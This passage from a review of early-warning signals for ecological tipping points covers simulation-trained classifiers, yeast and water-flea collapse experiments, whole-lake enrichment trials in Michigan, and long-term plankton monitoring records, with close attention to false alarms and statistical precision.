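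Work from 2026 extends this approach. Sevinchan and colleagues use in-context learning, in which a trained model adapts to examples supplied along with the new record. Du Plessis and colleagues report that these models, trained only on bifurcation-induced tipping, reached reasonable skill on tipping caused by noise or fast forcing. Other groups train networks to estimate how much time or additional forcing remains before tipping, which may be easier to interpret than a probability. Du Plessis and colleagues note that classifiers sometimes give a probability of 1 well before a system tips, and it is unclear what that means if the forcing could still change.

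Nathaniel and colleagues use prediction error as the indicator. They fit a linear model to predict the next values of a set of quantities calculated from the system's state, and a neural network can choose those quantities. When the forcing is fast, the model also takes the forcing as an input. In the simulated oscillator, variance and autocorrelation had risen whether or not a run tipped, but prediction error rose much more in the runs that tipped. Noise and other dynamics that the model fails to capture can also raise the error, so a rise is not specific to tipping. The analyst must also know which outside condition is driving the system and have a record of it.

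### What the training set assumes

Training on simulations solves the shortage of examples only if the simulated tipping systems resemble the real one. The simulated systems that don't tip matter just as much, because they determine what the classifier can recognise as harmless.

A classifier's probabilities depend on how common each class was in its training set. Suppose one is trained on equal numbers of records from four classes, three of which consist of records approaching a bifurcation, and its probabilities are accurate for records like these. If it gives a lake a 90% probability of tipping, the lake's record has raised the odds from 3:1 to 9:1, a likelihood ratio of 3. If only 5% of such lakes tip, the same record implies a probability of about 14%. An analyst can correct for this, but needs a prior from another source.

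An unrepresentative set of non-tipping examples is harder to correct. If every such example has constant stability and constant noise, the training data include no cases of sea ice giving way to open water, weather becoming more persistent, or vegetation declining steeply but smoothly. Autocorrelation rises in all three cases as it does before a bifurcation, so the classifier may assign them to a tipping class. Du Plessis and colleagues consider a representative set of non-tipping examples crucial for any operational warning system. Researchers can simulate the alternatives they think of, which makes their assumptions easier to inspect and change than those behind a trend in variance. They can also leave one kind of system out of training and measure how often the classifier gets it wrong. But they cannot measure false alarms from causes nobody has thought to simulate.

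Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin (2025), in *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment*, similarly object that an algorithm trained on simulations can miss events because it can discover only the warning features those simulations contain. Adjusting it with a few real records may not reveal the rest. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* reports that a recent machine-learning model performed poorly on real lake monitoring data.

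Falmagne and colleagues trained an algorithm on thousands of observed transitions instead of simulated ones. The data came from an online game where groups of users drew pictures on a shared canvas and overwrote each other's work. The researchers defined a transition partly as a change much larger than the recent average, so a change could only qualify if the picture had been fairly stable beforehand. Early versions of the algorithm learned to predict transitions from that stability, which came from the definition and was not a genuine warning. To prevent this, the researchers restricted the data to periods when the pictures were already stable, which cut the dataset by a quarter.

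## Laboratory populations driven to collapse

The organisms in a laboratory population produce the feedbacks and noise that a researcher would have to choose in a simulation, and the researcher sets only the pressure on the population. Researchers can also keep some populations under constant conditions as controls and count the populations that survive as well as those that collapse.

### Water fleas and their controls

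Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, raised replicate populations of *Daphnia magna*, a small freshwater crustacean. They gradually reduced the food for some populations until those died out, and kept conditions constant for the rest. The underfed populations showed statistical signs of slowing down before they crossed the threshold, but the controls did not. All four indicators gave evidence of the threshold as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, before the populations crossed it. Two indices that combined several indicators predicted it better.

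Besides ruling out chance, the controls helped Drake and Griffen detect signals that were otherwise obscured by temporary swings in the populations, which had begun before the food started to decline. A lake or a fishery has no such control, so its managers would need a good record from before the pressure began.

The water fleas probably crossed a transcritical bifurcation, at which a population shrinks gradually to zero. The experiment is therefore good evidence that critical slowing down occurs in living populations, but it does not test a warning of abrupt collapse.

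The 110-day figure comes from comparing groups of populations. In their likelihood reanalysis, Boettiger and Hastings found much weaker evidence for a single population.

### A threshold mapped in advance

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, wanted to test warning signals in a population with a fold whose location they already knew. They used budding yeast fed on sucrose (table sugar). Yeast cells break sucrose down outside the cell and share the simpler sugars this releases, so a cell with neighbours gets more food than a cell alone. Growth per cell was about 40% faster at intermediate densities than at low ones, and competition slowed growth again at high densities.

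Each day the researchers moved a small fraction of every culture into fresh medium. At a dilution factor of 750, they kept one part in 750, so the population had to multiply 750-fold in a day to maintain its density. Raising the dilution factor works like raising the death rate.

The group's simplified growth model shows how this creates two stable states. With the parameters the group used in later simulations, a very sparse population multiplies about 407-fold between transfers. At a dilution factor of 250, it grows 1.6-fold a day and recovers. At 500, it shrinks by about a fifth each day and dies out, while a denser population grows fast enough to persist.

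Dai and colleagues mapped the two states by starting cultures at many different densities and comparing each day's density with the next. The ratio between them is 1 at both the stable density and the critical density, below which cultures die out. Of the replicates that started near the critical density, some survived and others went extinct. The researchers repeated this at eight dilution factors. As dilution increased, the stable density fell and the critical density rose until they met at a dilution factor of about 1,600, as theory predicts for a fold. A later yeast study, *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, estimated the threshold at about 1,505, based on cultures that survived at 1,400 and died at 1,600. So even in this unusually well-understood system, the threshold is uncertain by perhaps a hundred units.

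For the test itself, Dai and colleagues held populations at fixed dilution factors until they settled, then tracked their density for five days. They computed the indicators across at least 46 replicates at each setting:

- The standard deviation more than doubled, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose more than fourfold. Both began to climb substantially at a dilution factor of around 1,000.
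- The autocorrelation time, which in theory equals the recovery time 1/α, rose from less than two days to more than a week at dilution factors above 1,200. For daily measurements, that takes φ from below 0.61 to above 0.87.
- Skewness did not change systematically. Simulations suggested that this many replicates could not have revealed a change.

In this experiment, variation began to rise at roughly 60% of the threshold dilution factor and autocorrelation at 75%. These figures measure how far from the threshold the signals appeared, not how long before a collapse, because each population was kept at a single dilution factor. Part of the rise in the coefficient of variation also came from a fall in average density, which cell counts alone would have shown.

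The number of replicates made the signal easy to see. Tracking 46 populations over five days gives 184 pairs of successive measurements, and if φ is 0.6, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.06. One population tracked for the same time gives four pairs and a standard error of roughly 0.4. An ecologist studying a single lake also has only one series, and can gather more pairs only by waiting while conditions change. *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* later reproduced the published trends, but it used the same yeast data, so it checks the calculations and is not an independent test.

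A separate set of cultures got a one-day shock of 30 grams of salt per litre. Those at low dilution factors recovered, and those at higher ones went extinct. The highest dilution factor tested was 825, about half the threshold and below the point where fluctuations began to grow noticeably. A strong enough shock could therefore kill a population before the indicators gave any clear warning.

### The warning depends on the pressure

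In the first yeast experiment, dilution was the only pressure, and it stayed constant within each population. In *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015) instead made conditions worse every day, in two ways. They computed the indicators each day across 20 replicates and compared them with those from populations under constant conditions, which showed no trend.

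| | Rising dilution | Falling sucrose |
|---|---|---|
| Daily change | Up 10%, from a factor of 500 | Down 20%, from a concentration of 5% |
| Estimated day of tipping | 16 | 20 |
| Kendall's τ, coefficient of variation | 0.71 (p = 0.00007) | 0.59 (p = 0.0002) |
| Kendall's τ, autocorrelation time | 0.27 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |

Under rising dilution, both indicators had increased substantially at least three days before the populations tipped. Yeast at these dilution factors doubles about ten times a day, so three days is about 30 generations, compared with eight for the water fleas, but it provides only three measurements. The autocorrelation time rose too late for τ to show a significant trend. The p-values are more trustworthy than those from sliding windows because each day's indicator uses new measurements. They are still somewhat too small, because deviations in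 the same 20 populations persist from one day to the next.

Falling sucrose gave a weaker warning than dilution, which could have been because Dai and colleagues changed the two at different speeds. To test this, they also held populations at a range of fixed sucrose levels, mapped the fold under those conditions, and compared the two pressures at equal loss of resilience. They defined resilience as the number of cells a population can lose and still recover, which is the gap between the stable and the critical density. For the same loss of resilience, the coefficient of variation still rose more under dilution.

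Variance and autocorrelation respond to the recovery rate, which is a different property from resilience. If the population is pictured as a marble in a cup, the recovery rate depends on how steep the cup is near the bottom, and resilience depends on how far away the rim is. Both reach zero at a fold, but they can decline at different rates before it. Dilution mostly lowered the recovery rate, whereas reducing sucrose lowered resilience while the recovery rate stayed fairly high. Salt, a third pressure, had an intermediate effect.

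Two pressures that change at once can cancel the warning altogether. Dai and colleagues simulated yeast whose carrying capacity, the density its food can support, fell from 176,000 to 52,800 cells per microlitre while the dilution factor eased from 1,000 to 600. Solving their model at the two ends of that path gives the following:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Cells per microlitre the population can lose | about 80,000 | about 34,000 |
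| Recovery rate per day | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| φ, daily measurements | 0.64 | 0.44 |

The population becomes far easier to wipe out while φ falls, so an analyst would conclude that it was getting safer. Dai and colleagues give the example of a wild species whose habitat keeps fragmenting while people hunt it less. This seems a serious limitation for conservation, where managers often relieve the pressure they can control while another keeps growing. It also qualifies the claim by Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes that signatures of slowing down are necessary but not sufficient for an approaching transition. They may be necessary close to a fold, but farther away, where a warning would be most useful, a population can lose much of its resilience without them.

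### Disturbing a population instead of watching it

Most of these indicators detect slow recovery indirectly, through fluctuations that nobody caused on purpose. Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, measured recovery directly. They put a microcosm of cyanobacteria under light stress, disturbed it, and timed how long it took to recover. The population recovered more slowly the closer it was to its tipping point.

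Too much light slows the growth of cyanobacteria, but a dense culture protects itself by shading its own interior. If the culture thins, more light gets in, growth falls and the culture thins further. Models predict a fold from this feedback, though Dai and colleagues object that the experiment did not locate the threshold directly. *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* strengthens the case for a fold because it found hysteresis between alternative stable states in light-stressed cyanobacteria. The cells also adapted during that experiment and departed from the predicted behaviour, and simulations with fixed parameters leave out such adaptation. A population might also tip because conditions change too fast, and *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems* uses cyanobacteria as its example.

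A deliberate disturbance can be worth many passive observations. Let r be the fraction of a disturbance that survives until the next measurement, and suppose an experimenter pushes the population k standard deviations away from a known stable state. Dividing the next deviation by the push gives an estimate of r with a standard error of

√(1 − r²)/k

Estimating r from n undisturbed observations gives an error of about √(1 − r²)/√n. A single push of k standard deviations gives the same error when n = k², so one push of five standard deviations estimates r about as precisely as 25 undisturbed observations.

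Pushing the system also separates its behavior from the noise acting on it, because more variable or more persistent weather does not change the average recovery from pushes timed independently of the weather.

Measuring recovery from deliberate perturbations is difficult near a threshold, where the information would be most valuable. The basin of attraction is small there, so a perturbation large enough to stand out from the noise may itself cause a collapse. Smaller perturbations are safer but need repeating, and each recovery takes longer near the threshold. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* reports that the signal-to-noise ratio in yeast populations worsened towards the tipping point, and that the populations had to be observed for longer.

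Few managers would agree to shock a whole fishery, but researchers can disturb small patches of an ecosystem. In *Evidence for 'critical slowing down' in seagrass*, researchers cleared plots on a tidal flat in Mauritania. Recovery was six times slower high on the shore, where the plants dry out more, than lower down. This is consistent with critical slowing down, but the study compared different places rather than following one meadow toward collapse. Biofilm and sediment build-up best explained the recovery rates, so the plots may have differed in ways unrelated to a nearby threshold.

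### From chosen organisms to unknown systems

These experiments support the dynamical plausibility of early-warning signals much more strongly than simulations could. They show that living populations recover more slowly as they approach a threshold, and in yeast this slowing came before a fold that the experimenters had mapped independently. But the researchers chose yeast because its cooperative feeding should produce a fold. They could be fairly sure that a rising indicator meant an approaching threshold because they knew the threshold existed and were pushing the population towards it.

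Outside the laboratory, researchers usually don't know which variables control a transition. Brock and Carpenter (2012), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*, call this a fundamental problem of early-warning indicators and add that if we knew those variables, we would simply measure them.

The control populations lived under constant, comfortable conditions, so they cannot be used to measure how often the signals give false alarms under stress. Experimenters could measure this by lowering the food supply to just above the collapse threshold and keeping it there, or by applying the same stress to a species that declines smoothly. But the resulting error rate would apply only to the species tested.

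In *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* (Jarvis-Cross, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), the signals failed to predict an epidemic that warming set off in the laboratory. Slowing down was plausible in this case too, because in theory an epidemic begins at a transcritical bifurcation, when each infected host starts to infect more than one other.

Some experimenters have responded by measuring more than abundance. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, fed the single-celled predator *Didinium nasutum* about 300 prey a day for 18 days, then changed the supply in four different ways. Adding body size to the abundance-based indicators improved the predictions. Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*,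 exposed *Paramecium caudatum*, the prey in the earlier experiment, to a gradually increasing dose of pollutant and tracked its movement, body form and numbers. As they had predicted, behaviour changed first, then the body, then abundance. A starving animal shrinks whether or not its population is near a bifurcation, so these measures may warn of gradual declines as well as abrupt ones. To use them, the observer must also know how the particular stress affects the organism being studied.

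## Whole-lake experiments

Ecologists have also tested early-warning signals on whole lakes in northern Michigan. They push one lake towards an abrupt change and monitor a similar lake that they leave alone. Unlike laboratory flasks, the lakes have weather, sediment and fish, but only a few lakes are used, whereas the yeast experiments had dozens of replicate populations.

### Adding bass to Peter Lake

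Peter Lake (2.7 hectares) and Paul Lake (1.7 hectares) were once the two basins of a single hourglass-shaped lake. An earthen dike now separates them, so that researchers can alter Peter and use Paul as a reference. They share the same weather, so a change that appears only in Peter probably has another cause.

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) set out to shift Peter Lake's food web from one full of small fish to one dominated by largemouth bass, like Paul Lake's. Small fish eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. Some also eat newly hatched fish, which helps keep bass rare. Once there are enough bass, they eat the small fish or drive them into the shallows, which should let more young bass survive. Larger zooplankton can then spread in the open water and eat more algae.

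Peter Lake had about 39 adult bass in early 2008. The researchers added 12 that July and 30 more in the summer of 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 there were nearly 1,300 young bass. By mid-August 2010, Peter Lake resembled Paul Lake in its small fish, zooplankton and algae.

Each summer, the team sampled fish, zooplankton and chlorophyll daily, and sensors recorded chlorophyll every five minutes. The team computed most indicators from the daily chlorophyll values of the preceding 28 days, so no indicator used later data. Windows shorter than about 20 days gave noisy results. Even with 28 values, an estimated autocorrelation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.16.

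The variance of chlorophyll in Peter Lake was high for most of 2009 and early summer 2010. Autocorrelation came close to 1 for about five weeks in summer 2009, and again in 2010 until late July. Skewness also rose, and slow fluctuations grew relative to fast ones. Paul Lake showed no comparable changes. In the three summers before the experiment, chlorophyll had varied slightly less in Peter than in Paul, relative to each lake's average, so Peter's higher variability was not a preexisting difference between the lakes.

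Carpenter and colleagues report that the signals appeared more than a year before the transition was complete, a lead time measured to the end of the transition rather than its start. By the summer of 2009 the algae were already swinging widely, as the team had predicted they would while the food web reorganised. Such swings raise variance and autocorrelation within a 28-day window, especially if the daily data are not detrended, and the published methods describe no detrending. The indicators therefore detected a food web that was already changing. This could help someone who monitored only algae, but anyone counting fish would have noticed the young bass that same summer.

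The team also tested whether a linear process could explain the chlorophyll records, and rejected that explanation for Peter (p = 0.011) but not for Paul (p = 0.184). The result supports a nonlinear change in Peter but doesn't identify a fold, and Carpenter and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism. The comparison also rests on a single pair of lakes. Thousands of measurements make the estimates more precise, but they don't show how often other lakes would behave the same way.

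### An alarm for data that arrive daily

A manager needs a rule for deciding each day whether the latest data justify an alarm. For their next experiments, the Michigan researchers used quickest detection, which compares an indicator in the manipulated lake with the same indicator in the reference lake. The method adds up the evidence of a difference as new data arrive.

A simple version shows how such a rule works. Let z be how far the indicator lies above its usual value in the reference lake, in standard deviations. Suppose the rule should detect a shift of two standard deviations. If the values follow a bell curve, today's z is exp(2z − 2) times as likely after such a shift as before it. The running score R is then updated as follows:

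new R = (1 + old R) × exp(2z − 2)

While z stays at 0, R settles at about 0.16. If z jumps to 2 and stays there, R rises to about 9, 71 and 528 on the next three days, crossing an alarm threshold of 100 on the third. If z is 2.5 for a single day and then returns to 0, R rises only to 23 and drops to about 3 the next day.

This rule is less cautious than it looks because its rolling windows overlap. One freak measurement can raise the indicator for four weeks, and each of those days counts as new evidence under the rule. Researchers therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate in trials on real lakes.

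Carpenter, Batt and colleagues (2015), in *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms*, tried quickest detection on two lakes. They added the same daily dose of nitrogen and phosphorus per square metre to Peter Lake and to Tuesday Lake, whose water is stained brown. Paul Lake again served as the reference. An indicator counted as raised when it was more than two standard deviations above its value in the reference lake.

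| | Peter Lake | Tuesday Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation raised | Within 15 days of the first dose | After about 14 days |
| Standard deviation raised | Within 15 days | After 80 days |
| Outcome | Cyanobacterial bloom after 70 days | Modest rise in algae, no cyanobacterial bloom |

Carpenter and colleagues (2015) count this as two correct forecasts out of two, if the two indicators are read together. But autocorrelation rose at about the same time in both lakes, so an alarm based on it alone would have been false in Tuesday Lake. Even a rule that required both indicators to rise would have triggered an alarm there after 80 days. Tuesday Lake counts as a correct negative only if that late alarm is treated as a response to the modest growth in algae. The method therefore made either no mistakes or one in two lakes, depending on the scoring rule.

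### Repeating the enrichment

*Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) reports on six whole-lake enrichments. Five produced a bloom, and in four of those at least one indicator gave a warning before chlorophyll peaked. Larger blooms had more warnings. Pace (2017), in *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss*, likewise describes many alarms before large blooms and few before weak ones. A method that misses mainly weak blooms would suit a manager who worries most about severe ones.

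Four detections out of five is encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 28% to over 99%. One enrichment without a bloom is far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Some of the six trials also reused the same lake in different years, so they provide less evidence about other lakes than trials in six separate lakes would.

The scoring was generous, too. A warning before the peak may come after the algae have started to grow. And the more indicators an analyst watches, the more likely at least one is to give a false alarm. With six independent indicators, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm over a summer, the chance of at least one is 47%.

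*Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* pools data from a later enrichment with data from earlier years, with and without added nutrients, to provide more evidence on false alarms. Alarms based on standard deviation were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent when researchers were pushing a lake towards a bloom as when they were not. For autocorrelation, no measured variable gave more true alarms than false ones.

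The ratio for standard deviation is useful, but it compares fertilised lakes with unfertilised ones, so the manager of a lake below farmland can't use it to judge whether that lake will bloom. Judging that would require data from many fertilised lakes that did not bloom, and the experiments produced very few.

The poor result for autocorrelation also gives reason to doubt that slowing down caused the warnings. Algae multiply, so their fluctuations tend to grow with their average abundance. If the average doubles and the percentage fluctuations stay the same, the standard deviation doubles without any change in the recovery rate. A rising standard deviation can therefore be a good practical sign of a growing bloom but weak evidence of a loss of stability.

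Measurements across space gave mixed results. Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, mapped a lake before an induced bloom and found that spatial variance and autocorrelation rose, with no discernible changes in the reference lake. In the later enrichment, *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* found that spatial indicators gave little or no warning. They varied greatly from one survey to the next, and their values in the two lakes overlapped.

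### Stopping the fertiliser

The 2011 study had left open whether people could prevent a transition by acting on a warning. In 2015 a team led by Michael Pace set criteria for when to stop fertilising Peter Lake, then fertilised it every day from 1 June. The warning signals met the criteria, and the team stopped on 29 June.

The researchers compared Peter Lake with one lake that received no added nutrients and another that they kept fertilising. The University of Virginia reports that algae in Peter Lake quickly declined to levels similar to the unfertilised lake's, while a large bloom formed in the lake that was still being fertilised. Pace told the University of Virginia (2017) that the system had detected warnings more than two weeks before the bloom, and that stopping the nutrients had reversed it.

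A later analysis of the sensor data makes the sequence less clear. Batt, Eason and Garmestani (2019), in *Time scale of resilience loss*, found that chlorophyll fluorescence in Peter peaked between about 9 and 19 June. Only then, between about 19 and 24 June, did the gap in autocorrelation between Peter and Paul widen sharply, and fluorescence was already low when the team stopped fertilising. Earlier analyses used hand-collected chlorophyll samples and phycocyanin, a pigment found in cyanobacteria, so they may have followed a different part of the algal community.

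Even a perfectly clear sequence of events could not show that the alarm was right. Algae need nutrients, so stopping the supply would probably reduce them whether or not the lake was close to a threshold. A direct test is impossible because it would require observing Peter Lake in the same summer with the fertiliser still flowing. The lake that stayed enriched is a partial substitute, but Peter and Tuesday had already responded differently to the same dose.

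A manager who responded to every alarm could not tell effective responses from unnecessary ones. Researchers could do so by randomly choosing whether to stop or continue fertilising each lake that had an alarm. The lakes they continued to fertilise would show how often a bloom follows an alarm when nobody intervenes. This would take many lakes, because even if eight out of ten bloomed, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from 44% to 97%. Researchers would also need fertilised lakes without an alarm, to find out whether they bloom less often.

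### Whether a bloom is a critical transition

Batt and colleagues describe two ways that extra nutrients could take a lake through a bifurcation. One is a fold involving phosphorus stored in the sediment. When phosphorus in the water is low, the sediment releases little. Above a certain level, the sediment releases much more, which keeps the water rich in nutrients. In their model, the clear state disappears when the annual input exceeds about 1.0 gram of phosphorus per square metre, and returns only when the input falls below about 0.52 grams.

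Adding fertiliser for one summer hardly tests that fold, because the modelled lake can take decades to settle after a change. When Batt and colleagues steadily raised the phosphorus input over 200 simulated years, the lake lagged so far behind its stable state that it passed the threshold without an abrupt jump.

They think the experimental blooms more closely resemble a Hopf bifurcation. In models of this kind, colonial algae are rare when nutrients are scarce. As nutrients increase, the colonies come to dominate, and the numbers of colonial algae, single-celled algae and zooplankton start to cycle. In these models, variance and autocorrelation rise before these changes. But a Hopf bifurcation can be gradual, so a bloom that matched the models would not necessarily be a critical transition in the narrow sense.

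It's also possible that the experiments crossed no bifurcation and the algae simply grew with the nutrient supply. Peter Lake's rapid recovery fits this explanation. It also fits a fold that the lake had not yet reached, but it counts against the lake having already entered a second stable state, which should have persisted after the fertiliser stopped. Even calling a bloom a regime shift is a problem if the bloom doesn't last. In the later enrichment, a large bloom crashed and a smaller one followed.

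Nutrient additions also did not reliably produce the same outcome. *Measuring resilience and stability with dissolved oxygen and pH data* describes five years of enrichment in which the results ranged from no bloom to substantial blooms, depending on environmental and ecological conditions. It evaluates whether oxygen and pH can distinguish alternative states of high and low algae. When algae increased, oxygen saturation rose above 120% and pH often exceeded 9. Those readings could help people recognise a bloom cheaply, but a difference between two states does not show that both are stable under the same conditions. The whole-lake enrichments therefore provide better evidence that fluctuations can warn of blooms than that critical slowing down causes the warnings.

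### How much time a warning gives

Wilkinson and colleagues found warnings 1 to 61 days before a bloom. *Ecosystem metabolism as an early warning indicator of lake algal blooms* (2026), which uses monitoring data from eight American lakes, treats lead times of days to weeks as the ones that matter to managers. One day might be enough to close a beach and two months enough to treat the water, but a manager can't tell from the alarm how soon the bloom will come.

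Measuring more often may not help much. Batt and colleagues averaged the 2015 sensor data over intervals ranging from five minutes to two days, and the gap in autocorrelation between the lakes widened at about the same time in every version, so daily sampling would have revealed the change about as early as five-minute sampling. But sampling every two days leaves only 14 values in a 28-day window, which raises the standard error of an autocorrelation of 0.5 to 0.23.

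The window itself causes a delay, because one week after a sudden loss of stability, three-quarters of the data in a 28-day window still predates the change. Shorter windows reduce this delay, but they were noisy in the 2011 experiment, which limits how much of it an analyst can remove.

Continuous monitoring is also expensive, and in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter acknowledges that it may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem. The researchers could end the pressure on Peter Lake in a day because they were adding the fertiliser themselves. Few managers can do that, and Lake Veluwe took 17 years to clear completely after its managers cut the phosphorus load. Pace limits his claim to lakes where people can rapidly reduce nutrients or treat the algae, and considers it better to keep nutrient inputs low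 from the start.

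## Monitoring records from lakes, seas and beehives

Most long ecological records come from routine monitoring, in which nobody controls the pressure on the system or keeps an undisturbed system for comparison. These programmes serve other purposes, so their sampling may be too sparse to show a change in recovery rate. Researchers who test warning signals on such records also have to decide afterwards whether a shift occurred and what kind it was, and the error rates depend on that decision.

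### Turning points and well-known shifts

*Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?* (Burthe, Henrys and colleagues, 2016) analysed 126 population records from British lakes and the North Sea. The records covered 55 kinds of organism, from algae to seabirds, and averaged 39 years. Burthe and colleagues looked for turning points, where a population's long-term trend switched between rising, falling and flat. They then checked whether an indicator had begun or stopped rising in the ten years before each turning point.

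| | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Signal followed by a turning point | 9% | 13% |
| Signal without a turning point | 53% | 47% |
| Turning point without a signal | 38% | 40% |
| Total cases | 170 | 152 |

For variance, then, a signal came before about one turning point in five, and a turning point followed about one signal in seven. Burthe and colleagues also tested whether the spacing between signals and turning points was more consistent than it would be if they were placed at random. Two of the 35 records with turning points passed, those for a freshwater alga and the pike in Windermere. Chance alone would produce about that many at the usual 5% level.

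This tests a very broad claim, because a flat population that starts to grow counts as a turning point even if nothing abrupt happened. Burthe and colleagues defend the choice by pointing out that theory predicts the same signals before smooth transitions. But that prediction applies to systems that are becoming more sensitive to their conditions, and a population can also start to grow because its food supply improved.

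Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, chose their cases more carefully. They picked five lakes, including Lake Veluwe, with well-documented shifts that ecologists could attribute to mechanisms capable of creating alternative states, such as competition between species. From these lakes they took 16 records that ended at an abrupt change, and computed autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness and the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations.

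At least one of the four indicators moved in the expected direction in 14 of the 16 records. Chance alone would produce about 15 such records if each indicator independently had a 50% chance of moving that way. Autocorrelation rose in ten records, standard deviation in nine, and both in five, about as many as expected if the two were unrelated. Only three of the 64 trends were significant against surrogate data for more than half of the window sizes. In the Lake Veluwe record, which tracked the amount of light blocked by particles other than algae, none of the four indicators moved in the expected direction.

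Gsell and colleagues also shortened the records a year at a time to see how early a warning would have appeared. Some signals appeared more than ten years before the shift. In 17 cases, however, the trend still pointed in the expected direction when only three years of data remained. A manager can't use a signal that is present from the start of the record to decide when to act. Gsell and colleagues had no comparable lakes without a shift, so they couldn't measure how often the same trends appear in such lakes.

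### Nine lakes and four critical transitions

*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, published by O'Brien and colleagues in 2023, addresses both problems by separating critical transitions from other abrupt changes and by including records in which no critical transition occurred. The data come from nine lakes in Europe, Israel, Japan and the United States, among them Windermere and Lake Washington, which the earlier surveys also used.

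O'Brien and colleagues classified the phytoplankton and the zooplankton of each lake separately, using yearly totals. They fitted curves that could contain a sudden break, first against time and then against a single measure of the environment that combined water temperature, nitrate and phosphorus. A break against time indicates an abrupt change, while a break against the environment indicates that a small change in conditions coincided with a large change in plankton. To count as a critical transition, a record needed both breaks and a two-peaked distribution. The curves before and after the break also had to overlap, so that the same conditions occurred with two different plankton densities, which is evidence of hysteresis.

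Four of the 18 plankton groups met the criteria, each in a different lake: the zooplankton of Lake Kasumigaura and Lake Monona, and the phytoplankton of Lake Kinneret and Lake Washington. Lake Monona met the criteria even though the earlier literature had not identified a regime shift there, while Lake Mendota, where earlier ecologists had recognised one, did not.

O'Brien and colleagues describe this classification as a best guess. It could miss a fold, because hysteresis becomes visible only if conditions at least partly reverse, and a lake under steadily growing pressure could cross a fold without showing hysteresis. It could also be wrong about the four, since only experiments or models of the lake can confirm that a fold caused any of them.

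Splitting the plankton into genera (groups of closely related species) gave 44 transitioning and 242 non-transitioning series. The 44 series come from only four transitions, so they are far from independent. The records before each transition ran for 9 to 30 years, with a median of 17. With yearly data and a window half as long as a 17-year record, each estimate of autocorrelation uses about eight values and has a standard error of about 0.3.

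Besides these rolling windows, O'Brien and colleagues used expanding windows, which start with half the record and add each new observation without dropping old ones. The expanding-window method raises an alarm when the indicator stays more than two standard deviations above its own running average for at least two time points. They applied each type of window to single genera and to combinations of genera. The table shows the estimated probability of classifying a series correctly, with 95% credible intervals.

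| Method | Monthly data | Yearly data |
|---|---|---|
| Several genera, expanding window | 0.59 (0.38–0.77) | 0.71 (0.47–0.87) |
| Single genus, expanding window | 0.57 (0.37–0.75) | 0.67 (0.45–0.84) |
| Single genus, rolling window | close to 0.5 | 0.29 (0.14–0.51) |
| EWSNet, a trained classifier | about 0.41 | about 0.41 |

Every interval in the table includes 0.5, the value for guessing. These results are also a best case, because O'Brien and colleagues tried different ways of removing trends and seasons and, for each method, kept the one that worked best on the transitioning lakes. Someone who never raised an alarm would have been right about 242 of the 286 series, or 85%. That figure isn't strictly comparable with those in the table, since the statistical model adjusts for differences between lakes and outcomes, but it is a reason to look at detections and false alarms separately.

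EWSNet is a neural network trained on simulated transitions. O'Brien and colleagues ran one version on the original values and another on series rescaled to the range 1 to 2. A method with an informedness of zero does no better than guessing.

| EWSNet version | Transitions detected | Non-transitions correctly identified | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values, monthly | 92% | 20% | 0.12 |
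| Original values, yearly | 88% | 6% | −0.06 |
| Rescaled, monthly | 12% | 77% | −0.11 |
| Rescaled, yearly | 8% | 97% | 0.05 |

The classifier almost always raised an alarm before rescaling and almost never did afterwards, and neither version distinguished the two groups. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the first version could still be useful where missing a transition is much worse than intervening unnecessarily. But a manager with that preference could intervene everywhere without running a classifier. EWSNet's developers recommend adjusting it to each lake, but O'Brien and colleagues did not do so because they wanted to test it as a generic tool.

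The most consistent indicator came from a weighted combination of genera, with weights chosen to make its fluctuations as autocorrelated as possible. It detected 62% of transitions in monthly data and 70% in yearly data, but it also gave false alarms in about half of the non-transitioning series. Combining genera does avoid having to pick one to watch. *Prolonged Instability Prior to a Regime Shift* (Spanbauer, Allen and colleagues, 2014) found that most of 109 diatom species in the sediment of a Montana lake gave no warning of a shift, and that nobody could have known beforehand which ones would.

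### Baltic copepods

In the late 1980s, the food web of the central Baltic Sea changed abruptly. *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* (Lindegren, Dakos and colleagues, 2012) looked for warnings in two kinds of copepod, small crustaceans that young cod and herring eat. *Pseudocalanus* declined during the shift, and *Acartia* increased. The monitoring data began in 1960, and an indicator counted as a signal if, before 1988, it left the 95% range of its own past values.

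The variance of *Pseudocalanus* rose sharply two years before the shift but stayed within its past range. The variance of *Acartia* left that range only after the shift. Autocorrelation fell significantly before or during the shift, whether the window covered 10, 15 or 20 years. An analyst relying on it would have concluded that the copepods were recovering faster from disturbances.

Greater measurement error could also have produced this combination. With ten yearly values per window, the indicators are also very imprecise.

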